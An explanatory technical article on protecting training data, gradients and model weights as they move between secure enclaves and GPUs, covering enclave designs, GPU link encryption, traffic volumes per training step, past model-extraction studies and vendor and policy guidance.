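# Protecting data and model weights between secure enclaves and GPUs during large-model training

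## What a secure enclave protects, and why training reaches beyond it

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that hardware isolates so that the machine's operator and other software cannot read or alter what runs there. Organisations use enclaves to process sensitive data on machines that belong to someone else, usually a cloud provider. Training a large AI model this way is harder than running an ordinary program because nearly all the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit outside the processor that holds the enclave. The training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the gradients (the direction and size of each adjustment) must travel between the enclave and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another, over links that the operator could tap or tamper with.

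Encryption has long protected data in storage and data moving across a network. Enclaves also protect data while a program is working on it, a practice the industry calls confidential computing. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) define an enclave by its assurance that data stays secret and that neither data nor code changes without permission. They assume an attacker who already controls the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, which is the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. These layers and the people who administer them make up the host, and the design treats all of it as untrusted.

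### From single processes to whole virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect part of a single process. The developer decides which code and variables go inside the enclave and uses Intel's development kit to put them there. This keeps the amount of trusted code small, but existing programs need adapting, and the host can read any secret the developer leaves outside the enclave. Memory was a harder limit. Michaud and colleagues report that in the first version, all the enclaves on a machine shared about 128 MB of protected memory. That is enough for about 64 million weights at two bytes each, while large models have tens or hundreds of billions. Intel loosened the memory rules in a second version, and in 2022 it said that only its Xeon server processors would keep SGX.

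A confidential virtual machine protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel offers this through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD through Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) points out that TDX, unlike SGX, does not require developers to change their applications. Confidential virtual machines matter for GPU work because NVIDIA's protected GPUs cannot operate without one, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of those GPUs.

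Both TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt each virtual machine's memory under a separate key, which the host never receives. The encryption engine is in the memory controller, at the edge of the processor chip. Data is readable in the registers and caches, and the engine encrypts it on its way to the memory chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that encryption happens there because encrypting at every cache access would be unacceptably slow, and the design already treats the processor package as trusted.

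Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory. The hypervisor decides which physical page backs each address the virtual machine uses, so it could restore an old copy of a page, or swap one page for another, without decrypting anything. SEV-SNP counters this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and the address where the page belongs. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine reads or writes its private memory, and raises a fault if there is a mismatch. A read therefore returns either the value the virtual machine last wrote or an error.

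Customers also need a way to check that they are dealing with such a machine before they send it anything. Attestation provides this check. The processor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine starts with, puts it in a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues note that an image with a backdoor still gets an accurate fingerprint.

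The host can still switch the virtual machine off, starve it of resources, or observe the timing of what goes on inside. Intel (2026) rates its memory protection as effective against software attacks, but only partly effective at keeping data secret from someone with physical access, and ineffective when that person replays old memory contents. One reason is that the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext, so an attacker with a probe on the memory bus can build up a dictionary over time. AMD excludes invasive physical attacks from its threat model. In a public cloud, the customer therefore trusts the provider to keep the hardware physically secure, even while distrusting it as operator of the hypervisor.

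### Why devices stay out of enclave memory

Disks, network cards and GPUs normally use direct memory access, which means they read and write a computer's main memory without involving the processor's cores. This would let the host easily bypass the enclave, since the host configures the devices and could instruct one of them to fetch a private page.

The processor therefore blocks such requests. On SEV-SNP machines, the unit that handles devices' memory requests checks the same ownership table as the processor cores and stops any transfer to or from a private page. On TDX machines, according to Intel's white paper, the hardware aborts any device access that tries to use a private memory key. In both designs, the virtual machine can mark some pages as shared, and devices may use those.

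The host can also read shared pages, so software inside the enclave must encrypt data before copying it into a staging buffer in shared memory (often called a "bounce buffer"). The device then collects the ciphertext from the buffer. This works well for a disk or a network card, which can store or deliver the data without decrypting it.

According to Gu and colleagues, the central difference between a GPU and other devices is that a GPU computes on what it receives, so code and data must end up in plaintext in its memory. Multiplying two matrices of AES ciphertext would give nonsense. An enclave that sends its work to an ordinary GPU therefore exposes that work to the host. To prevent this, the GPU needs a trusted mode that closes its memory to the host, and keys to decrypt what arrives. Newer hardware can also let a verified GPU access the enclave's private memory directly, which removes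 the need for the staging buffer.

### GPUs and the links between them

A GPU has many small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and fast memory in the same package. NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, typically has 80 GB of this memory. Each GPU in the company's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 288 GB, according to NVIDIA's product page.

PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express) is the standard link between a processor and its devices, including GPUs, network cards and storage drives. The enclave sends commands and training data to the GPU over this link. PCIe can also carry traffic between GPUs, but it is too slow for most large training runs, and NVIDIA sells a faster link, NVLink, for that purpose. A textbook from Manning puts the H100's PCIe bandwidth at 128 GB per second and its NVLink bandwidth at 900 GB per second. The gap is wider in practice when the GPUs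 add up their results, with the textbook giving roughly 8 to 12 GB per second for a server with only PCIe and about 475 GB per second for one with eight GPUs on NVLink.

NVIDIA doubled NVLink's bandwidth between the Hopper and Blackwell generations, to 1,800 GB per second per GPU. For Rubin, it lists 3,600 GB per second in its preliminary specification but 3,000 on the product page for the rack now on sale.

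NVSwitch chips join many NVLinks so that any GPU can reach any other at full speed. A Blackwell GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips, with one link from every GPU to every switch chip, according to Glenn Lockwood's technical notes. The switch chips also contain engines that can do some of the adding. Traffic leaving the rack passes through network cards onto InfiniBand or Ethernet.

### One training step, split over many GPUs

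Training repeats a single step many times. In each step, the software takes a batch of training text, commonly 4 to 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for recent language models. In the forward pass, the model processes the batch layer by layer and makes its predictions. The intermediate results of the layers are called activations. The software then measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

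*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to distributed training, calculates how much memory all of this takes in a common set-up. Each weight needs 2 bytes for itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimizer's running averages, or 16 bytes in total. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 GB, not counting activations. Holding that much takes 14 H100s or four of the Rubin GPUs.

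Engineers can divide the work in several ways, and the choice determines what the GPUs send one another. The table follows AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide*, which covers the software libraries that move data between GPUs.

| Form of parallelism | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs send one another |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model and its own share of the batch | Gradients |
| Fully sharded | A slice of all weights, gradients and optimizer data, and its own share of the batch | Weights in both passes, gradients in the backward pass |
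| Tensor | A slice of the weight matrices inside each layer | Activations in the forward pass, their gradients in the backward pass |
| Pipeline | A block of consecutive layers | Activations to the next block, gradients to the previous one |
| Expert | Some of the model's expert sub-networks | Tokens' activations, and later their gradients |

Data parallelism is the simplest form and suits a model that fits on one GPU. Each GPU has a copy of the model and computes gradients from its own examples. The GPUs then average their gradients to keep the copies identical. They use an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the numbers from all the GPUs and gives each one the total. To save time, the software starts the all-reduce on the last layers' gradients while the GPUs are still computing those of the earlier layers.

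Fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only a slice of the model on each GPU. Before computing a layer, the GPUs collect the missing slices of its weights from one another, then delete them afterwards. This happens once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Hugging Face puts the total traffic at three times the size of the model per step, compared with twice for plain data parallelism. The change is larger for weight security than for traffic volume, because the weights themselves now cross the links between GPUs twice per step, whereas plain data parallelism sends only gradients.

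With tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of a single layer. Each multiplies the activations by its own slice of the weight matrix, and the GPUs then combine the partial results, typically twice per layer in the forward pass. They can do little other computation while they wait. In Hugging Face's experiments, speed dropped sharply when the group grew from 8 GPUs to 16 and no longer fit in a single server, so engineers usually limit tensor parallelism to GPUs connected by NVLink. Racks that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink allow larger groups.

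Pipeline parallelism sends less data between GPUs. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, computes its block of layers and passes the activations to the next, and the gradients return in the reverse direction. Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) recommend it for deep models that will not otherwise fit.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Each token's activations are sent to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results are sent back. The amount of data sent between any two GPUs can therefore depend on the training text, unless the software pads the messages to a fixed size. For very long texts, engineers may also split the text among GPUs, which then exchange the intermediate data needed to process each part. Large runs combine several of these forms of parallelism.

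### A ring all-reduce with three GPUs

The usual method for an all-reduce arranges the GPUs in a ring, where each sends only to its neighbour. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it for three GPUs. Each GPU cuts its gradients into three chunks. Suppose each chunk is a single number. GPU 1 has 1, 2 and 3, GPU 2 has 10, 20 and 30, and GPU 3 has 100, 200 and 300. All three should finish with the sums, 111, 222 and 333.

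| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| After step 2 | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
| After step 3 | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After step 4 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

Steps 1 and 2 form the scatter-reduce phase. In step 1, GPU 1 sends its first chunk to GPU 2, GPU 2 sends its second to GPU 3, and GPU 3 sends its third to GPU 1. Each receiver adds the incoming number to its own. In step 2, each GPU passes on its new sum, and the receiver again adds its own number. Every GPU now holds the complete total for one chunk.

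Steps 3 and 4 are the all-gather phase, in which the finished totals travel around the ring and each receiver overwrites its old value. Fully sharded training uses the two phases separately, with all-gather to collect weights and the other phase to add up gradients.

With *n* GPUs, the procedure takes 2(*n* − 1) steps. If each GPU holds *S* bytes of gradients, it sends about 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S* bytes, or four thirds of *S* with three GPUs. For a model with 7 billion weights and two-byte gradients, *S* is 14 GB, so each of eight GPUs would send 24.5 GB in every training step.

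Lee and colleagues trust only the processor and GPU packages, so they treat both PCIe and NVLink as open to the attacker. A GPU therefore has to decrypt and check each chunk before adding to it, then encrypt the new sum before sending it to the next GPU in the ring. Even in the all-gather phase, where there is nothing to add, an intermediate GPU decrypts each chunk and re-encrypts it before forwarding it.

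Checking messages for tampering matters here as much as keeping them secret. If an attacker changed the 1 in GPU 1's first message to a 5, all three GPUs would finish with 115 instead of 111. Their copies of the model would still match, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### What AES-GCM guarantees on a link

NVIDIA's protected GPUs encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM, a widely used method that hides data and adds a tag that reveals any change. Both ends of the link hold the same secret key. For each message, the sender takes a fresh number, called the initialisation vector, and uses the AES cipher to turn the key and that number into a stream of random-looking bits. It combines this stream with the message to produce the ciphertext, then computes the tag from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Without the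 key, an attacker cannot read the message or, in practice, forge a tag for an altered one.

If an attacker recorded a genuine message and sent it again later, it would still carry a valid tag. The two ends prevent such replays through their choice of initialisation vector. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how each end keeps its own counter and advances it after every message. The receiver takes the number for the vector from its own counter and ignores any number the sender supplies. When a replayed copy arrives, the counter has moved on and the tag no longer matches. Without this rule, the host could resend old encrypted gradients and the GPU would accept them.

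The counter also keeps two messages from being encrypted with the same key and number. Such messages would use an identical stream of bits, which an eavesdropper could cancel out by combining the two ciphertexts. NVIDIA's software therefore changes the key before the numbers run out. Using a new number for each message also makes identical messages look different on the wire. The memory encryption described above does not hide repeated writes of the same data to one address in this way.

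AES-GCM does not hide a message's size or timing. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, and the tag adds a fixed amount. Anyone watching the link can see how many bytes each device sends to each other device, and when. Training traffic is regular enough that this information can reveal the model's size. For example, an observer who counts 24.5 GB leaving each of eight GPUs in every step, and guesses that they are running a ring all-reduce with two-byte gradients, can calculate that the model has 7 billion weights.

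## Listing what crosses each link and who could read or change it

A protection plan starts with an inventory of everything that leaves a trusted chip package during training. The table below gives one for a run inside a single server, with NVLink between the GPUs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and optimizer data, used to restart a run after a failure. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices.

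| Item | Link | How often | What an attacker gains by reading it | What an attacker gains by altering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | PCIe, after arriving from storage or a network | Every step | The training text | Planted examples that teach the model unwanted behaviour |
| Weights | PCIe when the run starts; NVLink in fully sharded training | Once, or twice per step if sharded | The model | A damaged or substituted model |
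| Gradients | NVLink | Every step | Traces of the training text, and a route to the final weights | Control over what the model learns |
| Activations | NVLink, in tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism | Many times per step | Information about the text in the batch | Wrong predictions, and so wrong gradients |
| Optimizer state | PCIe, when it leaves the GPU | At checkpoints, or every step if the software keeps it in main memory | A precise copy of the weights | Distorted updates in later steps |
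| Program code | PCIe | Mostly at the start | The model's design and the developer's methods | GPUs that run the attacker's program |
| Commands | PCIe | Many times per step | The order and size of operations | Skipped, repeated or misdirected operations |
| Checkpoints | PCIe, then storage or a network | At intervals the developer chooses | The whole model and optimizer state | A restart from an old or altered model |

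Gradients can be as sensitive as weights. An attacker who knows the starting weights and the optimizer's settings, and who records the summed gradients in every step, can repeat each update and reproduce the finished model. A company that adapts a publicly available model should assume that an attacker knows the starting weights.

Gradients can also reveal which tokens a batch contained. A language model's first layer is a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If the model doesn't reuse that table to produce its output, the gradient is zero for every row whose token is missing from the batch. The nonzero rows therefore identify the batch's tokens, but not their order.

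The program code matters to developers who guard their training methods as closely as their models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that these methods can bring large commercial and strategic advantages and are spread across source code, documents and people's heads. The source code can stay inside the enclave, but the compiled kernels must cross PCIe to reach the GPU.

Commands are easy to overlook because they hold no training data. Gu and colleagues list several kinds of traffic between the enclave and the GPU besides ordinary data copies, including requests to the GPU's management firmware, automatic movement of memory pages, instructions to clear memory, and error reports. Each takes its own path and has its own data format, so a plan that covers only the training batches misses the others.

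Link encryption also has no effect on text that someone altered before it reached the enclave. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. The developer has to check the data at its source.

### Traffic in one step of a 41-billion-weight model

A model with 41 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, has 82 GB of gradients at two bytes each. If it is trained on a server with eight GPUs using a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 82 GB, or about 144 GB, in every training step.

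The training text is tiny by comparison. The software stores each token as a 4-byte number, so a batch of 4 million tokens takes up 16 MB. Each GPU receives an eighth of the batch, or 2 MB, over PCIe and sends about 72,000 times that amount to the other GPUs.

Plain data parallelism would not fit here, because a full copy of the model and its optimizer data needs 656 GB at 16 bytes per weight, more than twice what a Rubin GPU holds. Engineers would more likely use fully sharded training, in which each GPU sends three times 7/8 of the size of the model's weights, or about 215 GB. Two thirds of this traffic is weights.

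| Traffic from or to one GPU | Link | Amount per step |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of the training text, with data parallelism | PCIe | 2 MB |
| Gradients, with plain data parallelism | NVLink | 144 GB |
| Weights and gradients, with full sharding | NVLink | 215 GB |
| Activations and their gradients, with tensor parallelism | NVLink | About 23,000 GB |

The last row depends on the model's shape. A model of this size could plausibly have 50 layers and represent each token with 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the activations for 4 million tokens come to 65.5 GB. If all eight GPUs share every layer, each GPU sends about 115 GB in an all-reduce of that amount. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so 50 layers need 200, and each GPU sends about 23,000 GB in total. The GPUs process the batch in small portions, but this doesn't change the total.

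With tensor parallelism, the links within a group carry activations rather than weights or gradients, because each GPU keeps its own slice of the weights and computes the gradients for that slice. The model derives these activations directly from the training text, so they could expose it. In principle, they could also expose the weights, since someone who collected enough inputs and outputs of the same layer could calculate the weights that connect them. Activation traffic grows with the number of tokens in the batch, whereas gradient traffic depends only on the size of the model.

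In all of these arrangements, the links between GPUs carry most of the secret traffic. Lee and colleagues focused their measurements on those links because the GPUs exchange gradients in every step, while transfers from the enclave are infrequent.

PCIe still needs protection because it carries the data an attacker could use most directly. The 2 MB is the text itself. A checkpoint containing the full-precision weights and the optimizer's running averages takes 12 bytes per weight, or 492 GB for this model, and an attacker who reads one can use it without reconstructing anything.

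A large model's size makes it somewhat harder to steal over a network. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) therefore recommends limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and suggests, as one option, a cap of 1 percent of the model's size per year. It also warns that a thief may not need the full file, since models still work reasonably well with weights reduced to 4 bits each, which would shrink this model to about 20 GB.

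Such caps can't apply to the links between GPUs, because fully sharded training passes the whole model between them twice in each step. On a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends its neighbour every slice of the weights except the one the neighbour already has, so someone who could read everything leaving a single GPU would collect seven eighths of the model in one pass. The attacker would still have to store the recording and get it out of the building, and limits on outgoing data may help at that point.

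### Who could read or alter the traffic

Malicious host software needs no special equipment to reach the PCIe traffic. It can copy, change, delay or delete whatever passes through the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues assume that this software can also interfere with the GPU, for example by installing different firmware, moving the GPU from one confidential virtual machine to another, or detaching and reattaching it.

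An administrator can do all of this and can also reach the GPUs through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in most data-centre servers that technicians use to control the machine remotely. The controller has its own network connection and can reach the GPUs without going through the main processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that when NVIDIA's GPUs are in confidential mode, the setting that closes their memory to the host, they block every path from this controller to a customer's data and report only basic information about the card's health. The GPUs also switch off the port that engineers use to debug the chip.

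Another tenant of the same cloud has fewer opportunities, at least in the set-ups that NVIDIA supports for confidential training. These give whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so two customers never compute on the same chip at once. Gu and colleagues note that the published GPU attacks they list, including some that spy through shared caches, typically require the attacker and the victim to share direct access to the GPU. Customers do use the same GPU one after another, but according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, session keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Tenants may also share network equipment when a run spans several servers.

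Someone with physical access could attach a device to the wires, such as a PCIe analyser, which sits between a processor and a card and records everything that passes. These analysers are common in the industry because engineers use them to debug new chips. NVIDIA includes this kind of tapping, for example on PCIe or the memory bus, among the attacks its design should withstand.

Assumptions differ about whether an attacker can reach NVLink. Lee and colleagues assume that one can, but NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper servers encrypts PCIe traffic and leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. A developer who uses that mode has to trust anyone who can physically reach the server not to read or change the traffic on NVLink, which carries by far the most data.

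None of these protections help if an attacker gets inside the enclave, because the encrypted links would carry the attacker's commands just as they carry the developer's. The enclave, a confidential virtual machine, holds the training data and the keys and has full control over the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues therefore treat any break-in there as a failure of the whole system. Possible routes in include flaws in the processor's own protection, a vulnerable software library, or a developer's employee with a valid login.

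### What vendors leave out of scope

Vendors do not promise that a run will finish. The host can still stop the virtual machine, and NVIDIA excludes such denial of service from its threat model. For a training run, the direct loss is the work done since the last checkpoint.

The host can also tamper with the run by stopping the virtual machine and returning an older checkpoint when the software tries to load the latest one. The older file is genuine, so its encryption and tag are valid. The software can detect the switch only if it has a trusted record of which checkpoint came last, which the developer has to provide.

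NVIDIA also excludes what it calls sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe the connections inside it or the GPU's memory. They consider this difficult and risky because the layers in a modern package are dense and the attacker is likely to destroy the chip. Attacks on memory modules outside the processor package are cheaper, and vendors' claims about them vary.

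Side channels are indirect leaks, for example through timing or power use. Lee and colleagues describe them as outside NVIDIA's threat model, though the company does close some. Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which record how busy its parts are and could help an outsider infer what it is computing. NVIDIA also offers a development mode with the same encryption but working counters, so programmers can find out why their code is slow. Operators should check that runs with real data don't use this development mode.

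### Models reconstructed from unprotected GPUs

Two studies from 2020 show what observers could learn from GPU traffic before GPUs encrypted it. Both examined small image-recognition models that had finished training and assumed that the attacker physically possessed the machine, as the buyer of a device with a built-in model would.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, recorded the PCIe traffic between a processor and three models of consumer GPU. They wanted to know whether protecting the processor and the GPU separately was enough if the link between them stayed open. From the traffic for a single image, they rebuilt three complete models, including the weights, in 5 to 17 minutes each. They then compared the copies with the originals on 10,000 test images, and the accuracy was identical:

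| Model | Weights and other parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

Zhu and colleagues had to do a lot of reverse engineering, because NVIDIA does not publish the format of its commands and only 1 to 2 percent of the recorded packets were useful. Their recording device had only 8 GB of memory, and the traffic from a 500 MB model slightly exceeded what it could hold in one direction. The 41-billion-weight model in the example above is about 2,700 times as large as the biggest one they copied, and they did not try to follow a training run. These obstacles came from the equipment and the undocumented formats; the link itself had no protection. They put encryption first among the possible defences, but noted that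 the GPUs then on sale had no hardware for it.

In *DeepSniffer*, Hu, Liang and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who could not read any data and could see only which memory addresses the GPU used, how much it read and wrote, and how long each kernel took. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the sequence of layers from these signals, then worked out how the layers connected and roughly how large they were.

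This revealed the model's architecture but none of its weights. To test whether the architecture was useful, the researchers designed images meant to fool the original model. These fooled it 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 percent for images made without knowledge of the architecture.

Encrypting PCIe removes the plaintext that Zhu and colleagues relied on, but it does not by itself stop the method of Hu and colleagues, which was built to work on encrypted data. Newer hardware makes that second method harder to use. The GPU in their experiment had its memory on separate chips, connected by wires on the circuit board, whereas NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have their memory inside the package. An observer outside the package can no longer see the memory addresses, but can still see the timing and size of transfers on the external links.

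### Who asks for confidential computing

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, defines five levels of security for model weights. Confidential computing appears at the fourth, which should stop most routine operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. The experts disagreed about much of what the upper levels should contain, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

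RAND qualified the recommendation with "when available" because it judged in mid-2024 that the GPU versions were not yet ready for production. It also set three conditions. The enclave must withstand physical attacks, which RAND said GPU implementations at the time did not. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the enclave and never leave it. The enclave may run only signed, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

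RAND wrote the third condition for a model that answers users' questions. A training run can't meet it as written, because the run's purpose is to produce weights and it has to save checkpoints. A reasonable equivalent would let the code release weights only if they are encrypted under a key the developer controls. The report also covers only theft, not attacks that alter gradients without copying anything, so a plan based on RAND's levels would need to add integrity checks.

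AI companies have asked for similar protection. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures, including trusted computing for AI accelerators such as GPUs. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* says the aim is to verify each GPU cryptographically and keep the weights encrypted until they are loaded. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, later discussed the subject in a speech at an infrastructure conference, covered in The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that the company's requests included secure execution paths in both processors and accelerators.

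An Anthropic white paper explains how to design such a system to protect users' data, the model's weights, or both. It deals with inference, the use of a finished model, so it does not cover the exchange of gradients.

In Europe, the request has reached official guidance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (the initials stand for general-purpose AI) sets out how developers can meet the safety and security rules of the EU's AI Act. For weights that a developer has not released, it asks for:

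- encryption during transport and storage, with at least 256-bit security;
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents without power;
- confidential computing "as appropriate" while the weights are in use, in hardware-based enclaves that support attestation.

It separately asks developers to check training data for signs of tampering. These duties last until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. They do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

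CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. A developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, but the Act's rules for these models are binding. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission will enforce them.

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves developers to decide when confidential computing is worthwhile. The Code's measures on encryption and confidential computing cover only model parameters and do not mention gradients, activations or the links between GPUs. A developer could encrypt every stored copy of the weights, run the CPU's part of the job in an enclave, and still send 144 GB of readable gradients from each GPU in every step. Whether this would satisfy the Code is debatable, but it would not keep the model from someone who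 knew the starting weights and could read those links.

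## Choosing an accelerator with a trusted mode

A developer who trains inside enclaves needs accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that have their own trusted mode. Researchers designed several such modes before NVIDIA sold one. The designs changed different parts of the machine, and each left something exposed.

### Research designs

On an ordinary GPU, the driver (the program on the main processor that controls the GPU) assigns GPU memory to programs. A host that controls the driver can map a page containing a customer's weights into its own program and read them. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) removes this power by making the driver send every memory request to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives commands and passes them to the rest of the chip. The command processor records who owns each page, blocks sharing of protected pages, and clears them when the program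 ends. The customer's software runs in a CPU enclave, establishes keys with the command processor, and encrypts its data and commands.

Graviton leaves the GPU's arithmetic cores and memory controller unchanged, because extra checks there could slow every calculation. This is safe only if nobody can tap the memory. Volos and colleagues argue that server GPUs meet this condition, since their memory is inside the chip package and its connections run through silicon. NVIDIA later made the same assumption for its data-centre GPUs. No GPU had the new command processor, so the researchers emulated it on NVIDIA Titan cards and measured an overhead of 17 to 33 percent, most of it from encryption. Graviton does not address side channels or denial of service. It covers physical attacks on PCIe and the host's memory bus, but not on links between GPUs.

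*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposes HIX, which leaves the GPU unchanged and changes the path to it. HIX moves the driver into an SGX enclave and adds checks to the processor and the PCIe hardware that stop any other software from reaching the GPU's controls or rerouting its traffic. This lets an ordinary GPU serve an enclave. However, HIX defends against malicious software, not against someone with a probe on the PCIe wires.

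Both designs need new hardware, which takes years to reach data centres. Honeycomb, by Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), avoids the wait by using software. It analyses each GPU program before it runs and admits only those it can show will stay within their own memory. SAGE, also from 2023, attests the GPU in software. The GPU runs a routine that computes a fingerprint of its own code within a strict time limit, which altered code would miss because it would need extra instructions. The timing is weak evidence unless the verifier knows exactly which GPU is responding and how fast it runs. Software also can't add encryption circuits to a chip, so to protect the links between GPUs, either system would have to encrypt on the same arithmetic units that do the training.

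Two of Graviton's designers later worked with the British chip company Graphcore, which makes the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) accelerator. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes adding encryption engines for PCIe and a separate security chip that gives each board an identity and signs its attestation reports. The additions took up less than 1 percent of the IPU and left its cores and memory system unchanged.

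The IPU prototype needs no enclave on the main processor. A GPU receives commands from the driver while it runs, so the driver has to be trustworthy. An IPU's compiler instead writes into the program, in advance, what each of the chip's 1,472 cores will do and when data will move. The host delivers encrypted data but can't change the order of operations. Organisations that train a model together can each compile the program and check that their compiled versions match before they release their keys.

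On a development board, the protection added less than 5 percent to training time, and the system ran up to 17 times as fast as one that trained on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The prototype did not encrypt the links between IPUs, or the link between the IPU and its security chip. Vaswani and colleagues attributed both gaps to the prototype's constraints and said that later chips could fix them. The unencrypted links between IPUs are a serious problem for large models. An IPU has about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so the 656 GB needed to train a 41-billion-weight model would fill about 730 IPUs, which would exchange data in plaintext.

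### NVIDIA's three generations

NVIDIA offered confidential mode on its Hopper GPUs to early users in July 2023 and released it generally in February 2024, according to the document history in Nertney and Mandakolathur. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October NVIDIA extended confidential computing to two newer systems, Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 (Intel or AMD) processors.

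The table below sets out the options. A dash marks details missing from both Sina's report and NVIDIA's product page.

| Generation | Product | GPUs per confidential virtual machine | Encrypted links | CPU | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | 1 | PCIe | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX | 580.65.06 in the August 2025 release |
| Hopper | Air-cooled HGX servers, in Protected PCIe mode | 8 | PCIe, but not NVLink | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX | 570 or later |
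| Blackwell | HGX B200, HGX B300 | Up to 8 | PCIe and NVLink | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX | 580.65.06 for one B200; 595.71.05 in NVIDIA's B300 tests |
| Blackwell | RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 1 | PCIe | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX | 580.65.06 in the August 2025 release |
| Blackwell | Grace Blackwell NVL72 | – | – | NVIDIA Grace | – |
| Rubin | HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 | – | – | x86 | – |
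| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | –; one protected domain covers 72 GPUs | PCIe and NVLink | NVIDIA Vera | – |

NVIDIA gives driver 570 and firmware 1.7.0 as the minimum versions for eight Hopper GPUs. Its August 2025 release notes list driver 580.65.06 (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports driver 595.71.05 as the version used in its tests, not as a minimum. Buyers can check exact pairings of GPU, firmware, driver and mode in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.

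Multi-GPU support is worth checking because NVIDIA's documents have been inconsistent about it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. The release notes from the same month gave a limit of one GPU and described it as temporary. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers, now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use but does not list the B300 or any Rubin product. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support status changes quickly.

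A GPU's generation doesn't guarantee that it has a confidential mode. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, has a Blackwell GPU but no confidential mode, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. The RTX PRO 6000 does have the mode, but its memory chips are outside the GPU package, so NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them, which it doesn't need to do for memory inside the package.

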